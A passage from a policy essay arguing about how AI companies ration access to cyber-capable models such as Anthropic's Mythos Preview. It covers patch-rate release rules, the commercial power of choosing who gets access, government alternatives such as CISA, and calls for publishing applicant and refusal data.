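With a limit of 10%, the wait would be 50 days for systems with a 15-day half-life, 299 days for a 90-day half-life and more than three years for network appliances. If the rule included unsupported devices, the company could wait for ever. Even Qualys' customers had 9% of their 2025 records open after a year.

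The lead over rivals is only four to seven months, so the rule would often keep the model from defenders long after attackers had something similar. It would also be hard to enforce fairly, because outsiders can't scan private networks, and a company that wanted to release its model early could choose to measure browsers.

Anthropic's access terms cover the applicant's identity, work and security, but don't require that anyone else has patched. Measuring how many organisations have installed a fix would be more useful for deciding where to send help than for deciding when to widen access. If scans showed that most customers of one router maker hadn't installed a fix after 60 days, the AI company could pay for contractors to visit them, or ask the maker why the update was so difficult. A fixed final date for wider release would stop the slowest operators from delaying everyone.

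### Private companies as gatekeepers

Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Its "kingmakers" headline refers to the commercial power that comes with choosing who gets access. Security companies with the best models may build products that rivals can't match, and AI companies can earn money from a model they consider too dangerous to sell openly. An AI company therefore has a reason to favour large customers, even if it also wants to protect small ones.

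O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that restricted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while independent open-source maintainers have to deal with what the models find. The claim about access is now too strong, because Anthropic accepts individual maintainers with an ordinary paid plan and proof of identity, and OpenAI includes them in its subsidised programme. But maintainers still have to deal with the findings, as the thousands of reported but unpatched vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scans show.

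The arguments for a limited release support choosing some organisations first, but they don't support letting the seller choose them. In June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. Vendors would have had no head start over attackers if the model had been released to everyone or to nobody. Supporters of private selection can also say that somebody had to choose quickly. For the medium term, though, Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might be the best home for such work.

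OpenAI similarly argues that these capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", although it too decides who gets its strongest security models. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days. If Anthropic removed a contractor for misuse, the contractor's clients could lose the service even if they did nothing wrong.

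A government agency would be more accountable, at least to its own country's citizens. CISA is the obvious American candidate, and its former director Jen Easterly suggested in April that it could coordinate the response to Mythos. But Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration had cut the agency's funding and staff and proposed further cuts.

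Politics could also affect whom a government protects. Nextgov/FCW reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier this year, after the company refused to loosen its rules on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The White House then ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's technology, but a judge suspended the ban in March. An American agency would also have little reason to protect a hospital in Kenya before one in the United States.

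Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Outsiders could judge the companies' choices better if they knew who had applied and who had been refused. OpenAI's total of 2,000 includes security companies, defence organisations and police forces, but doesn't show how many of the rest are utilities, schools or charities. Publishing a breakdown by size and sector, with refusals and waiting times, would give attackers nothing useful.
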